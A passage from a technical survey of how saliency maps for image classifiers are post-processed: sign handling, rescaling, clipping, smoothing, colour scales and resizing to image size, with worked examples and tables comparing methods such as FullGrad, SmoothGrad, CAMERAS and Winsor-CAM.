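| Turning 8 into 3 (higher is better) | 8.26 | 12.93 | 11.92 | 10.81 | 1.41 |
| Removing 50% (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Removing 70% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Removing 90% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.12 |

The first result makes sense, because the task is to find strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks, and absolute values don't distinguish those strokes from the ones the digits share. But the standard deviations were 21.44 with absolute values and 18.20 without, several times the difference of 4.67 between the averages, so which method does better could easily vary from one digit to the next.

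The second result may depend on what "least salient" means for a signed map. If the program removes pixels with the lowest values first, it starts with the strongest evidence against the digit. Removing that evidence changes the output, so the signed map scores badly even though its information is correct. A map of absolute values puts the pixels that don't matter at the bottom, which is what the test requires. At 90% the advantage nearly disappeared, with 0.55 against 0.63 and standard deviations of about 0.3.

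Integrated gradients did best at removal because, with a black baseline, they give every black pixel a value of zero, and blacking out a black pixel doesn't change the image.

On ImageNet and CIFAR-100 photographs, leaving out both the absolute value and the rescaling made FullGrad score worse on the pixel-removal and remove-and-retrain tests. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise choosing the post-processing to suit the dataset and the measure that matters most for the application. This is sensible only if the measure reflects what the user wants to know, since otherwise the map is just being tuned to score well.

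### Signs at the input pixels

An earlier and widely used rule depends only on the dataset. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) recommended keeping the signs of pixel gradients on MNIST and taking absolute values on ImageNet. MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. In photographs, the sign depends on the context. A dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background are both evidence for the class "ball", but the dark ball has negative gradients, because making it darker would raise the class score, and the white ball has positive ones.

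Smilkov and colleagues based their advice about the sign on how the maps looked, and later measurements only partly support it. The two tests by Srinivas and Fleuret disagreed even though they used the same dataset, so a rule based only on the dataset, such as "keep signs on MNIST", is too simple.

*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) modified five gradient methods to use only positive gradients, only negative gradients or absolute values, and tested them on photographs. The models were a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, an EfficientNet for skin lesions and a DenseNet-161 for places. The table gives the average score of the modified methods divided by that of the originals.

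| Test | Gradients used | ImageNet | Skin lesions | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | Positive only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| | Negative only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Absolute values | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Positive only | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| | Negative only | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| | Absolute values | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Absolute values gave the best insertion scores, as Smilkov and colleagues would predict, but positive gradients alone did better at deletion on all three datasets. The choice hardly mattered for skin lesions. Using negative gradients alone lowered the insertion score by only 2%. If negative gradients marked pixels that were evidence against the class, restoring those pixels first should have lowered the score much more.

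In hidden layers, an activation measures how strongly a feature is present, so a negative gradient is much closer to evidence against the class, and the explanation with the two balls doesn't apply. It is therefore reasonable to take absolute values at the input of a photograph classifier but keep the signs in hidden layers. FullGrad instead applies the same absolute value everywhere.

### An electrocardiogram study with both outcomes

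In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) found that the best way to handle the sign can change within a single network. They trained a one-dimensional ResNet to tell normal from abnormal electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. Experts marked the important stretches of 20 recordings. The researchers then compared those marks with input attributions for the separate leads and for the signed sum of all 12, which they projected onto a 3D path through the heart.

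| Rank correlation with the experts (95% interval) | Absolute values | Positive values only | Signed values, min-max rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate leads | 0.18 (0.11 to 0.23) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06) |
| Sum of the leads | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.08) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.29) |

For the summed leads, taking absolute values made the correlation with the experts negative, but the interval includes zero, so the agreement was lost rather than reversed. For the separate leads, absolute values worked best.

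One possible reason is that signs in a single lead flip with the waveform and carry little meaning, as with the dark and bright balls. Summing 12 leads cancels many of those flips, and the remaining sign shows whether a moment counts for or against the diagnosis. If so, taking absolute values after summing can also do harm. But the sample is only 20 recordings, and Dobiczek and colleagues used the same recordings to choose the best attribution method for each treatment and to make the comparison.

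### Where zero lies

A ReLU also assumes that zero separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, question this for networks that end in a softmax, where adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, adding a constant $\delta$ to the weights that connect channel $k$ to every class therefore preserves the predictions but changes the map for each class by $\delta\, a_k(u)$.

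Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". Subtracting 1 from the channel's weight for every class gives −0.5 and −0.8. The network's score for "cat" still exceeds its score for "dog" by the same margin, but both weights are now negative, so a ReLU may remove the channel from both maps.

Oh and Noh's remedy is a second output layer trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. With Grad-CAM, it raised localisation accuracy on ImageNet from 37.04% to 44.68% for VGG-16 but lowered it from 41.14% to 40.34% for ResNet-50. Oh and Noh also keep only the positive weights of the new layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The resulting map explains the new layer, although the old one still makes the prediction.

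Subtracting the average over all classes solves this with less computation, because any constant added to every class cancels out. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) does this with its class scores at each position. Keeping the signs after the subtraction improved pointing game results in some cases, but it also produced prominent regions of evidence against the class. Setting those regions to zero gave cleaner maps of the target object.

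The shift is probably small in most trained networks. With the usual training loss, the gradients of one channel's final-layer weights add up to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes their average. That average starts near zero, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, brings it closer. Oh and Noh show that zero could lie elsewhere without changing the predictions, but ordinary training does little to move it.

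### Telling cancellation from absence

To tell whether a signed sum near zero reflects cancellation or a lack of evidence, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, divide the size of the signed sum by the sum of the sizes:

$$\mathrm{coh}(u) = \frac{\lvert P - N \rvert}{P + N}.$$

This is the absolute value of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 when all contributions have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. For the pairs in the first table, it is 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. When every contribution is zero, the ratio is 0/0, so a program has to check whether $P + N$ is close to zero before using the result.

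Trędowicz and colleagues apply the measure to VideoMamba, a video model that processes image patches as a sequence instead of through stacked convolutional layers. They compute the ratio over all blocks and channels together, then multiply each position's signed score by the square of the ratio. For the pair 1 and −3, the sum of −2 is multiplied by 0.25, giving −0.5.

On 2,000 clips from each of two datasets, weaker weighting generally did better when the test replaced removed regions with the clip's average value. When the test dropped those regions from the sequence instead, weaker weighting still helped identify important frames but did worse at identifying important regions.

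Using the ratio as a weight also defeats part of its purpose, because positions with cancelling evidence become as dark as empty ones. Showing the ratio and $P + N$ as separate maps would distinguish the two cases. In a convolutional network, both maps need only the gradients and activations the program already has. If the program stores $P$ and $N$ for each layer, it can produce all four versions of the map later without another backward pass. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes a similar split at the input, with one map for pixels that would raise the score if brighter and another for those that would raise it if darker.

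## Rescaling and clipping the values

The values in one channel's map may peak at 10 and those in another's at 0.03, while a screen shows brightness only from 0 to 1. Most programs therefore rescale each map, usually with the min-max formula:

$$\hat m(u) = \frac{m(u) - \min m}{\max m - \min m}.$$

Rescaling a single map doesn't change how its positions rank by salience, so a test that removes pixels in that order gives the same result with or without rescaling. Grabska-Barwińska could therefore leave it out when she tested one layer at a time. Rescaling matters when a program adds several maps, compares them or applies a fixed threshold.

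### What min-max rescaling loses

Suppose a strong and a weak channel have these values at four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong channel | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Weak channel | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 4.03 | 10 | 2 |
| Strong channel, rescaled | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weak channel, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of rescaled channels | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

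The weak channel moves the highest point of the merged map from position 3 to position 2, even though its largest value is 0.3% of the strong channel's.

A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 NeurIPS paper worried about this loss of magnitude and asked them to be open about how post-processing affects the results. The final paper has a section on post-processing, where they report that FullGrad did much better at pixel removal on MNIST digits when they took absolute values but didn't rescale. They didn't find this on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, and they don't explain the difference. Perhaps many channels have little to do with a simple digit, and rescaling amplifies them.

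The formula also subtracts the minimum. A channel with values of 8, 9, 10 and 9 becomes 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so its first position looks empty even though its original value was 80% of the peak.

In signed maps, rescaling moves zero to $-\min m/(\max m - \min m)$, which also varies from map to map. If one map runs from −2 to 8 and another from −8 to 2, zero ends up at 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. An irrelevant background then looks dark in the first map and bright in the second.

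For a constant map the formula gives 0/0, and programs handle this differently. A copy of the pytorch-grad-cam code on Hugging Face subtracts the minimum and then divides by the new maximum plus $10^{-7}$, which turns a constant map into zeros. PyHealth, a Python library for health data, leaves a constant map unchanged. The added $10^{-7}$ in the first program can also lower the peak of other maps, from 1 to 0.5 if the values span only $10^{-7}$.

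### Comparing images and classes

Min-max rescaling gives every non-constant map a maximum of 1, even when the network assigns the class a probability near zero. Comparing two rescaled maps therefore can't show which class or image had the stronger evidence.

Smilkov and colleagues compared two classes in the same photograph by scaling each class's gradient map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting one from the other. They coloured positive differences red, negative ones blue and zero grey. Because each map is scaled separately, the result compares the maps' patterns but not their strengths. Suppose the "cat" map runs from 0 to 10 and the "dog" map from 0 to 0.1. A pixel with 5 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog" becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and turns blue, the colour for "dog", although its "cat" value is over 60 times larger.

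Rescaling each channel can remove all information about the class from a layer's map. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet-50, the gradient just before the final ReLU is $v_k/Z$ where the ReLU is active and zero elsewhere. Here $v_k$ is the class's weight on channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. FullGrad multiplies this gradient by the bias, takes the absolute value and rescales each channel, so the active positions become 1 and the others 0. This cancels both the class weight and the bias, so FullGrad's published formula gives the same map of this layer for every class unless a weight is exactly zero.

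To compare maps, a program has to scale them all with the same limits. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) does this for maps that show where a network detects a concept, such as stripes. It takes the upper limit from example images that contain the concept and the lower limit from images that don't. Each limit is the median, over those images, of the map's contraharmonic mean (the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values), which gives high values more weight than an ordinary mean does. The method clips new maps to these limits and rescales them so that the lower limit becomes 0 and the upper limit becomes 1. An image with only a faint trace of stripes therefore gets a faint map. A set of reference photographs could provide limits for class maps in the same way.

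### Rescaling each channel or each layer

FullGrad rescales every channel and then adds them all. Grabska-Barwińska first sums the channels of a layer, then takes the absolute value and rescales the result, so each layer contributes one map with a peak of 1. In VGG-16 this changes the balance between fine and coarse maps considerably:

| Block | Grid | Channels | Share if each channel counts equally | Layers | Share if each layer counts equally |
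|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 128 | 3% | 2 | 15% |
| 2 | 112×112 | 256 | 6% | 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 56×56 | 768 | 18% | 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 28×28 | 1,536 | 36% | 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 14×14 | 1,536 | 36% | 3 | 23% |

Using one map per layer instead of one per channel reduces the last six convolutional layers' share of the maps from 73% (3,072 of 4,224) to 46% (6 of 13). Grabska-Barwińska similarly writes that FullGrad over-emphasises low-resolution maps.

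These shares are only a rough guide, because maps with the same peak can have very different totals. A map with one bright cell adds less than one that is bright everywhere. Cell size also matters, since one cell covers far more of the image in block 5 than in block 1.

Grabska-Barwińska's experiments don't show which option gives better maps, because her FullGrad baseline also rescales each layer. For a direct test, the layer version would have to take absolute values before adding the channels, as FullGrad does, so that only the rescaling differs.

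A program can also keep the channels separate but rescale them together, using the smallest and largest values in the whole layer. This keeps weak channels weak relative to strong ones. In code, the two versions may differ only in the axes over which the program takes the minimum and maximum. To check which version a program uses, a user can pass its rescaling function two channels, one with values ten times those of the other. If both come back with a peak of 1, the program rescales each channel separately.

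### Why deep layers dominate FullGrad

*Winsor-CAM* gives the larger activations of deep layers as another reason why they dominate FullGrad, but FullGrad's published formula doesn't support this. Its terms for the hidden layers contain biases and gradients but no activations, and rescaling each channel removes any difference in size.

Large activations wouldn't dominate the saliency map even without rescaling. Suppose someone doubles a filter's weights and bias, then halves the next layer's weights for that channel. The filter's activations double, but the class score stays the same. The gradient at the filter's output halves while the bias and activations double, so neither the bias-gradient nor gradient × activation changes.

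The number of channels is a better explanation for the imbalance between layers. It would matter even if all the channels of a layer were rescaled together, because 512 channels that agree on a position can add up to far more than 64 can. Reducing the activations would therefore not restore the balance, but dividing each layer's sum by its number of channels would help. *Winsor-CAM* reports that even its worst fixed setting beat FullGrad, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two methods also differ in what they extract and how they weight the layers.

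### Keeping zero in place

For signed maps, the simplest alternative is to divide by the largest absolute value:

$$\hat m(u) = \frac{m(u)}{\max_v |m(v)|}.$$

Dividing a signed map by its largest absolute value puts every value between −1 and 1, leaves zero at zero, and keeps positive and negative values comparable. Olympus, a machine-learning research toolkit, instead makes separate maps of the positive and negative gradients and divides each by its own extreme. This also leaves zero at zero, but if the original values range from −0.1 to 10, the positive and negative evidence will appear equally strong.

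| Method | −2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max rescaling | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Division by the largest absolute value | −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Separate division of each sign | −1 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Clipping at ±2, then division by 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing each map by its largest absolute value gives them all the same peak strength. The scale depends on a single value, so one extreme pixel can make the rest of the map nearly invisible.

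### Clipping at a percentile

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than average. They recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a map may look almost entirely black. For example, if the largest value is 100 and the 99th percentile is 5, 99% of the pixels have at most 5% of full brightness without clipping. With clipping, a pixel with a value of 5 gets full brightness.

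Clipping at the 99th percentile makes the top 1% of the pixels equal, so the map no longer has a unique highest point. In a 224×224 map, the top 1% is about 500 pixels, the area of a 22×22 square. If the decisive detail is smaller than this, the clipped map can't show which part of it mattered most. In a very sparse map, where fewer than 1% of the values are above zero, the 99th percentile is zero, and clipping there sets the whole map to zero.

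Clipping at the 99th percentile can saturate a large volume of a brain scan. A scan of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) contains 7.2 million voxels, so about 72,000 would appear at full brightness. If each voxel is one cubic millimetre, that is several times the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. After clipping, a map that correctly peaks in the caudate could look the same as one that has equally high values in many other regions.

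Clipping can also change a map's score. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, measure the share of a map's total that lies inside the correct region. If that region is one voxel with a value of 50, and ten voxels outside it have a value of 5 each, the share is 50%. Clipping at 5 lowers it to 5 out of 55, or 9%, although the network and its gradients are the same. Dividing the whole map by a constant would leave the share unchanged.

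### Smoothing

A program can smooth a map by replacing each value with an average of its neighbourhood. This removes speckle but blurs boundaries, and the result depends on whether the absolute value comes first. With a three-cell average and zeros beyond the border, a small map changes as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
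| Absolute value, then smoothing | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Smoothing, then absolute value | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the last row, the two cells that had all the evidence are dark and their empty neighbours are bright. A pipeline that takes absolute values, smooths, clips at the 99th percentile and then scales avoids this error, but it discards the signs.

SmoothGrad averages over images instead of neighbouring pixels. It adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, makes a gradient map $M$ each time and takes the mean:

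$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues argue that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average is more meaningful than any single gradient. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range worked well for them, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. Each sample needs a forward and a backward pass.

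Whether it helps depends on the images. Siegel and colleagues used about 45,000 brain scans and trained networks to predict measurements of a single structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They adjusted the measurements so that only that structure carried information about them. To check this, they removed the structure from the scans, and the networks lost almost all ability to predict the measurements. SmoothGrad located the right structures consistently, while Grad-CAM often missed them. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad.

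Their overview charts also use min-max rescaling, which gives the best score in each row a 1 and the worst a 0, however close the two are. The unscaled scores in their supplementary tables are therefore better for judging how large the differences are.

### Colour scales and overlays

The last step turns the values into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of colour scale can strongly affect the impression a map makes. They based this finding, like their advice on clipping, on their own viewing of maps rather than a study of viewers, so it doesn't show how often a colour scale leads people to a wrong conclusion.

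The colour scale alone can change how a map looks. PyHealth uses the "jet" scale, which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red. Its middle is much brighter than either end, so when a map is printed in grey, the most salient spot can look like a dark hole with a bright ring around it. For saliency maps, a scale that gets steadily brighter avoids this. For signed maps, a scale with a neutral colour at zero and contrasting colours on either side works well, provided the rescaling has kept zero in place.

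The direction of the scale also varies. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, by default maps the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0, and its documentation warns that this flips the magnitudes. A program that draws high values as bright will then highlight the least important regions.

Laying the map over the photograph changes the colours again. The code on Hugging Face adds the coloured map to the photograph and divides by the largest value in the sum. If the largest value is 2, pure red becomes pink over a white area and dark red over a black area. Two positions with equal saliency then look different because of the photograph, so it is safer to print the map on its own next to the overlay.

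### What a caption must state

Readers of a saliency map need to know which class it explains and that class's score, since rescaling hides how strong the evidence was. They also need to know how the program treated signs, whether it rescaled channels, layers or only the merged map, and what smoothing and clipping it applied. A colour bar should show the direction of the scale and the original values at its ends, and the caption should indicate whether neighbouring pictures share that scale. The bar for a signed map must also mark zero.

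A complete caption can still be short, as in this example: "Gradient × activation for 'tiger cat' (score 14.2). We summed the channels with their signs, then took absolute values, and divided each layer by its maximum before adding the layers. We clipped the merged map at its 99th percentile, 6.1, and did not smooth it. In both panels, black is 0 and white is 6.1 or more."

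## Resizing the maps to the image

A program has to scale all the maps to the same size before it can add them across layers or overlay the result on the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives a 7×7 map for a 224×224 image. Each cell covers 32×32 pixels, so the program has to fill 50,176 pixels from 49 values. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that 99.9% of the values in such a map come from interpolation.

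### Three ways to fill in the pixels

Nearest-neighbour resizing gives every pixel the value of the cell that covers it, so the result is a mosaic of 49 flat squares.

Bilinear resizing places each value at the centre of its square and blends the four nearest centres. For a pixel that lies a fraction $s$ of the way from one column of centres to the next, and a fraction $t$ of the way from one row to the next, the value is

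$$m = (1-s)(1-t)\,m_{00} + s(1-t)\,m_{10} + (1-s)\,t\,m_{01} + s\,t\,m_{11}.$$

If two neighbouring cells in the same row have values 2 and 6 and their centres are 32 pixels apart, a point on the line between the centres, 8 pixels from the first, has $s = 8/32$ and gets the value 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

Bicubic resizing computes each pixel from 16 cells and gives some of them negative weights, which makes the slopes smoother but can push values outside the original range. In a row of cells with values 0, 8, 8 and 0, a common version gives 9 halfway between the two middle cells. For 8, 0, 0 and 8 it gives −1, so resizing can add negative values to a saliency map that had none.

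Programs also differ in where they place the cell centres. Some put the first centre 16 pixels from the edge, in the middle of its square. Others, such as PyTorch with its "align corners" option, put it at the edge and space the centres 37 pixels apart. Switching between the two can move a peak near the border by about 16 pixels, slightly more than the 15-pixel tolerance in the pointing game.

All three methods are linear, so enlarging two maps and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then enlarging the sum. FullGrad enlarges every channel's map separately, but a program can take absolute values and rescale each channel, add up the channels that share a grid size, and then enlarge each sum. For VGG-16, this replaces 4,096 enlargements with four. The shortcut doesn't work if an absolute value or a ReLU comes between the enlarging and the adding, because these are not linear.

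### Smooth outlines and broken sums

The smooth outlines in an enlarged map come from the interpolation formula. If two photographs produce the same 49 map values, their enlarged maps have identical outlines, even if a dog's back is 20 pixels lower in one photograph.

Bilinear interpolation also adds shapes to the map. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) noticed crosses and rhombuses in bilinear maps. The brightness around a single bright cell on a 7×7 grid falls to half its peak 16 pixels away horizontally or vertically, but only 13 pixels away diagonally, so the cell's outline looks like a rounded rhombus.

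If a map's values add up to the class score, resizing the map also changes that total, by a factor that depends on the map's original resolution. In Grabska-Barwińska's ResNet-50 without biases, every layer's map adds up to 20.2. Nearest-neighbour resizing raises this to about 20,700 for a 7×7 map, because it copies each cell's value to 1,024 pixels, but only to 81 for a 112×112 map, where each cell fills four pixels.

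Dividing each map by the number of pixels per cell restores the sum for nearest-neighbour resizing, and for bilinear resizing if each cell's value is placed at the centre of its square of pixels. With aligned corners, no single divisor works, because a corner cell adds about 364 times its value to the sum and an inner cell about 1,381 times. Restoring the sum doesn't make the individual pixel values meaningful, since the network never calculated a contribution for each pixel.

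### Measured effects of the resizing method

*Winsor-CAM* compares the three methods on six networks and 928 PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, each containing one class of object. The table shows results for Grad-CAM at the last layer on correctly classified images. Higher is better in every column.

| Network | IoU, bilinear | IoU, nearest | IoU, bicubic | Insertion, bilinear | Insertion, nearest | Insertion, bicubic |
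|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.353 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.752 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.392 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.615 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.777 |
| VGG16 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.360 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.794 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.658 | 0.651 | 0.655 |

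Nearest-neighbour maps had the lowest IoU on all six networks. They scored only 0.005 to 0.015 below bilinear maps, but the consistency of the gap suggests that it is real. Objects have rounded outlines, so the square blocks in nearest-neighbour maps fit them slightly worse.

Nearest-neighbour maps had the best insertion scores on four of the six networks, most clearly on ResNet50. But they had the worst deletion scores on five, including ResNet50 (0.352 against 0.320 for bilinear, where lower is better), so the higher insertion scores are poor evidence that blocky maps explain the network better. Those scores may partly reflect the test procedure, which restores the image in 50 steps of about 1,000 pixels. Each step covers almost exactly the area of one cell in a 7×7 map, so a nearest-neighbour map restores the image block by block.

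Bicubic and bilinear maps scored nearly the same except on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the distance between the map's centre of mass and the object's was 9.4% of the image diagonal with bilinear and 8.1% with bicubic. This may be a side effect of the negative values that bicubic interpolation produces, since min-max rescaling then raises the empty background above zero and moves the centre of mass towards the middle of the image, where the object often is.

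The IoU figures don't support another claim in *Winsor-CAM*, that merged maps depend less on interpolation because fine maps from early layers smooth over the coarse ones, though it may be true of how the maps look. For a plain average of all layers, nearest-neighbour resizing lowered the IoU by 0.010 to 0.017, at least as much as for the last layer alone.

The choice of resizing method mattered far more in Grabska-Barwińska's tests on VGG-16, where replacing bilinear resizing with an operation she calls "linear" halved the measured effect. Maps from hidden layers beat the plain input gradient with bilinear resizing, but all of them did worse than it with "linear". She doesn't define "linear", so it's unclear which operation she used. The result still shows that a comparison between hidden-layer maps, which need enlarging, and input gradients, which don't, can depend on the resizing.

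### What lies under a bright cell

Enlarging a map assigns each value to the pixels directly under its cell, but the value depends on the cell's whole receptive field. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a cell's theoretical receptive field has 150 times the area of the 16×16 pixels it covers. A cell over grass can therefore be bright because of a dog beside it.

The effective receptive field is smaller, but still far larger than the cell. Kim and colleagues estimated it for the same layer by averaging, over many images, the gradients of the layer's output with respect to the pixels. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically fitted the result closely ($R^2 = 0.99$). Under that Gaussian, less than 4% of the influence on a cell comes from the 16×16 pixels it covers.

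In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) conclude that enlarging the map has no theoretical justification. They compare classifiers with segmentation networks, which learn to label every pixel. That training encourages a segmentation network to keep information about a location in the matching cell. A classifier is trained only on the combined result for the whole image, so its cells need not match the parts of the image beneath them. Class activation maps for DeepLab, a segmentation network whose filters have gaps between their weights, can look like a checkerboard even when the object is in one place.

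In practice the maps do reasonably well. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the cases in which a map misses the responsible pixel as rather artificial, and Grad-CAM could not achieve its pointing game results if cells had no relation to the pixels below them. But this evidence concerns whole objects, so it doesn't justify reading a map at the scale of a single cell, for example to decide whether a network used a dog's collar or its neck. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't justify this either, because it covers the contribution of each cell, not of the pixels under it. A more direct check is to take the gradient of the cell's value with respect to the input pixels, which needs one more backward pass.

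### Spreading each cell over its receptive field

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing bilinear interpolation with a method that reflects the size of the receptive field. Each cell of the 14×14 map spreads its value over the image as a Gaussian, and each pixel adds up what it receives from all 196 cells:

$$m(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, \exp\left[-\left(\frac{(x-16i)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-16j)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\right],$$

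where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the fitted values of about 32 and 33 pixels. They tested this with VGG-16 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation images. The table gives the average drop with half of the pixels kept (lower is better).

| Map | Bilinear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| Signed sum of gradient × activation | 79.2 | 39.9 |

Gaussian spreading helped Grad-CAM a little, made Grad-CAM++ worse and turned the signed sum from the worst map into the best. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothing already built into Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which use one weight per channel. A Gaussian smooths those maps a second time, but the signed sum keeps the gradient at each position and has no smoothing of its own. After spreading with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the signed sum looked much like Grad-CAM.

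The experiment shows that smoothing matters a great deal for the signed sum on VGG-16. It doesn't show that the receptive field gives the right amount of smoothing, because Kim and colleagues report no scores for other widths. A Gaussian of 20 or 45 pixels might have done as well. The formula also gives more weight to the middle of the image. It doesn't divide by the total weight each pixel receives, and a pixel in the corner has cells on only two sides, so a flat map comes out about four times brighter in the centre than in the corners. Since photographers tend to put objects in the centre, this may account for part of the improvement.

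A Gaussian map shows how uncertain the location is more accurately than a bilinear one, but it can't reduce that uncertainty, because the same symmetrical blob appears whether the cause was to the left or right of the cell.

### Enlarging the image instead of the map

Jalwana and colleagues get a finer grid by enlarging the photograph. At about 1,000×1,000 pixels, ResNet-50's last layer has roughly 32×32 cells instead of 7×7. CAMERAS works as follows:

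1. Enlarge the image to several sizes, from 224×224 up to about 1,000×1,000. Jalwana and colleagues used seven steps.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards at each size, and skip any size at which the predicted class changes.
3. Resize the last layer's activations and gradients to 224×224 with bilinear interpolation, and average each of them over the sizes.
4. Multiply the averaged gradients by the averaged activations, sum over channels, drop negative values and rescale.

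The first step of the printed algorithm contains a mistake. Its formula adds a larger increment each time and passes 1,000 pixels at the fourth size, so the sizes were probably meant to be evenly spaced.

The table shows the method's percentage of hits in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007 and on COCO, a dataset of about 50,000 validation photographs of everyday scenes.

| Network and method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
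|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, CAMERAS | 94.2 | 88.8 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| VGG-16, CAMERAS | 86.2 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 50.7 |

The improvement is large on ResNet-50 and slight on VGG-16. Jalwana and colleagues credit part of it to keeping the gradient at each position, but this can't be the reason on ResNet-50 if they used the output of the last block. The gradient there is the same at every position, so at each size the map equals Grad-CAM's. In that case, the improvement must come from the enlarged images, which give a finer grid and shrink the receptive field relative to the scene. ResNet-50's field of 483 pixels covers less than half the width of a 1,000-pixel image.

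Jalwana and colleagues also offer a proof that the averaged maps are at least as accurate as the map from the original size, but it assumes that all the maps approximate one true high-resolution map. A network trained on 224×224 images may respond differently to a dog's ear enlarged to fill a quarter of that area, so the maps partly describe how the network behaves on the enlarged images instead of the original. The method needs several passes instead of one, and a 1,000×1,000 image has about 20 times as many pixels as a 224×224 one.

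*FeatUp* (2024) uses a separately trained upsampler to enlarge the network's internal features from 14×14 to 224×224, then computes the class activation map from the result. In tests on a vision transformer, the finer maps scored better than the usual ones. However, the extra detail comes from the upsampler, which had no part in the original prediction.

### Why strides leave a pattern

Enlarging a map also enlarges any regular pattern in it, and strided convolutions create such a pattern. Take a one-dimensional filter with weights 0.5, 1.2 and −0.25, and suppose the gradient at each of its outputs is 1. With a stride of 1, the filter applies all three weights to every input position away from the border, so each of these positions gets a gradient of 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.25 = 1.45. With a stride of 2, it applies only the middle weight to every second position, which gets 1.2, and only the two outer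 weights to the positions in between, which get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The gradients therefore alternate between 1.2 and 0.25 even though the image has no such pattern. With a 1×1 filter and a stride of 2, as in some of ResNet-50's skip connections, three of every four positions get no gradient through that path.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in two dimensions, where it looks like a checkerboard. On a 56×56 grid, the pattern repeats every 8 pixels of the enlarged map. Bilinear resizing softens it into ripples but doesn't remove it.

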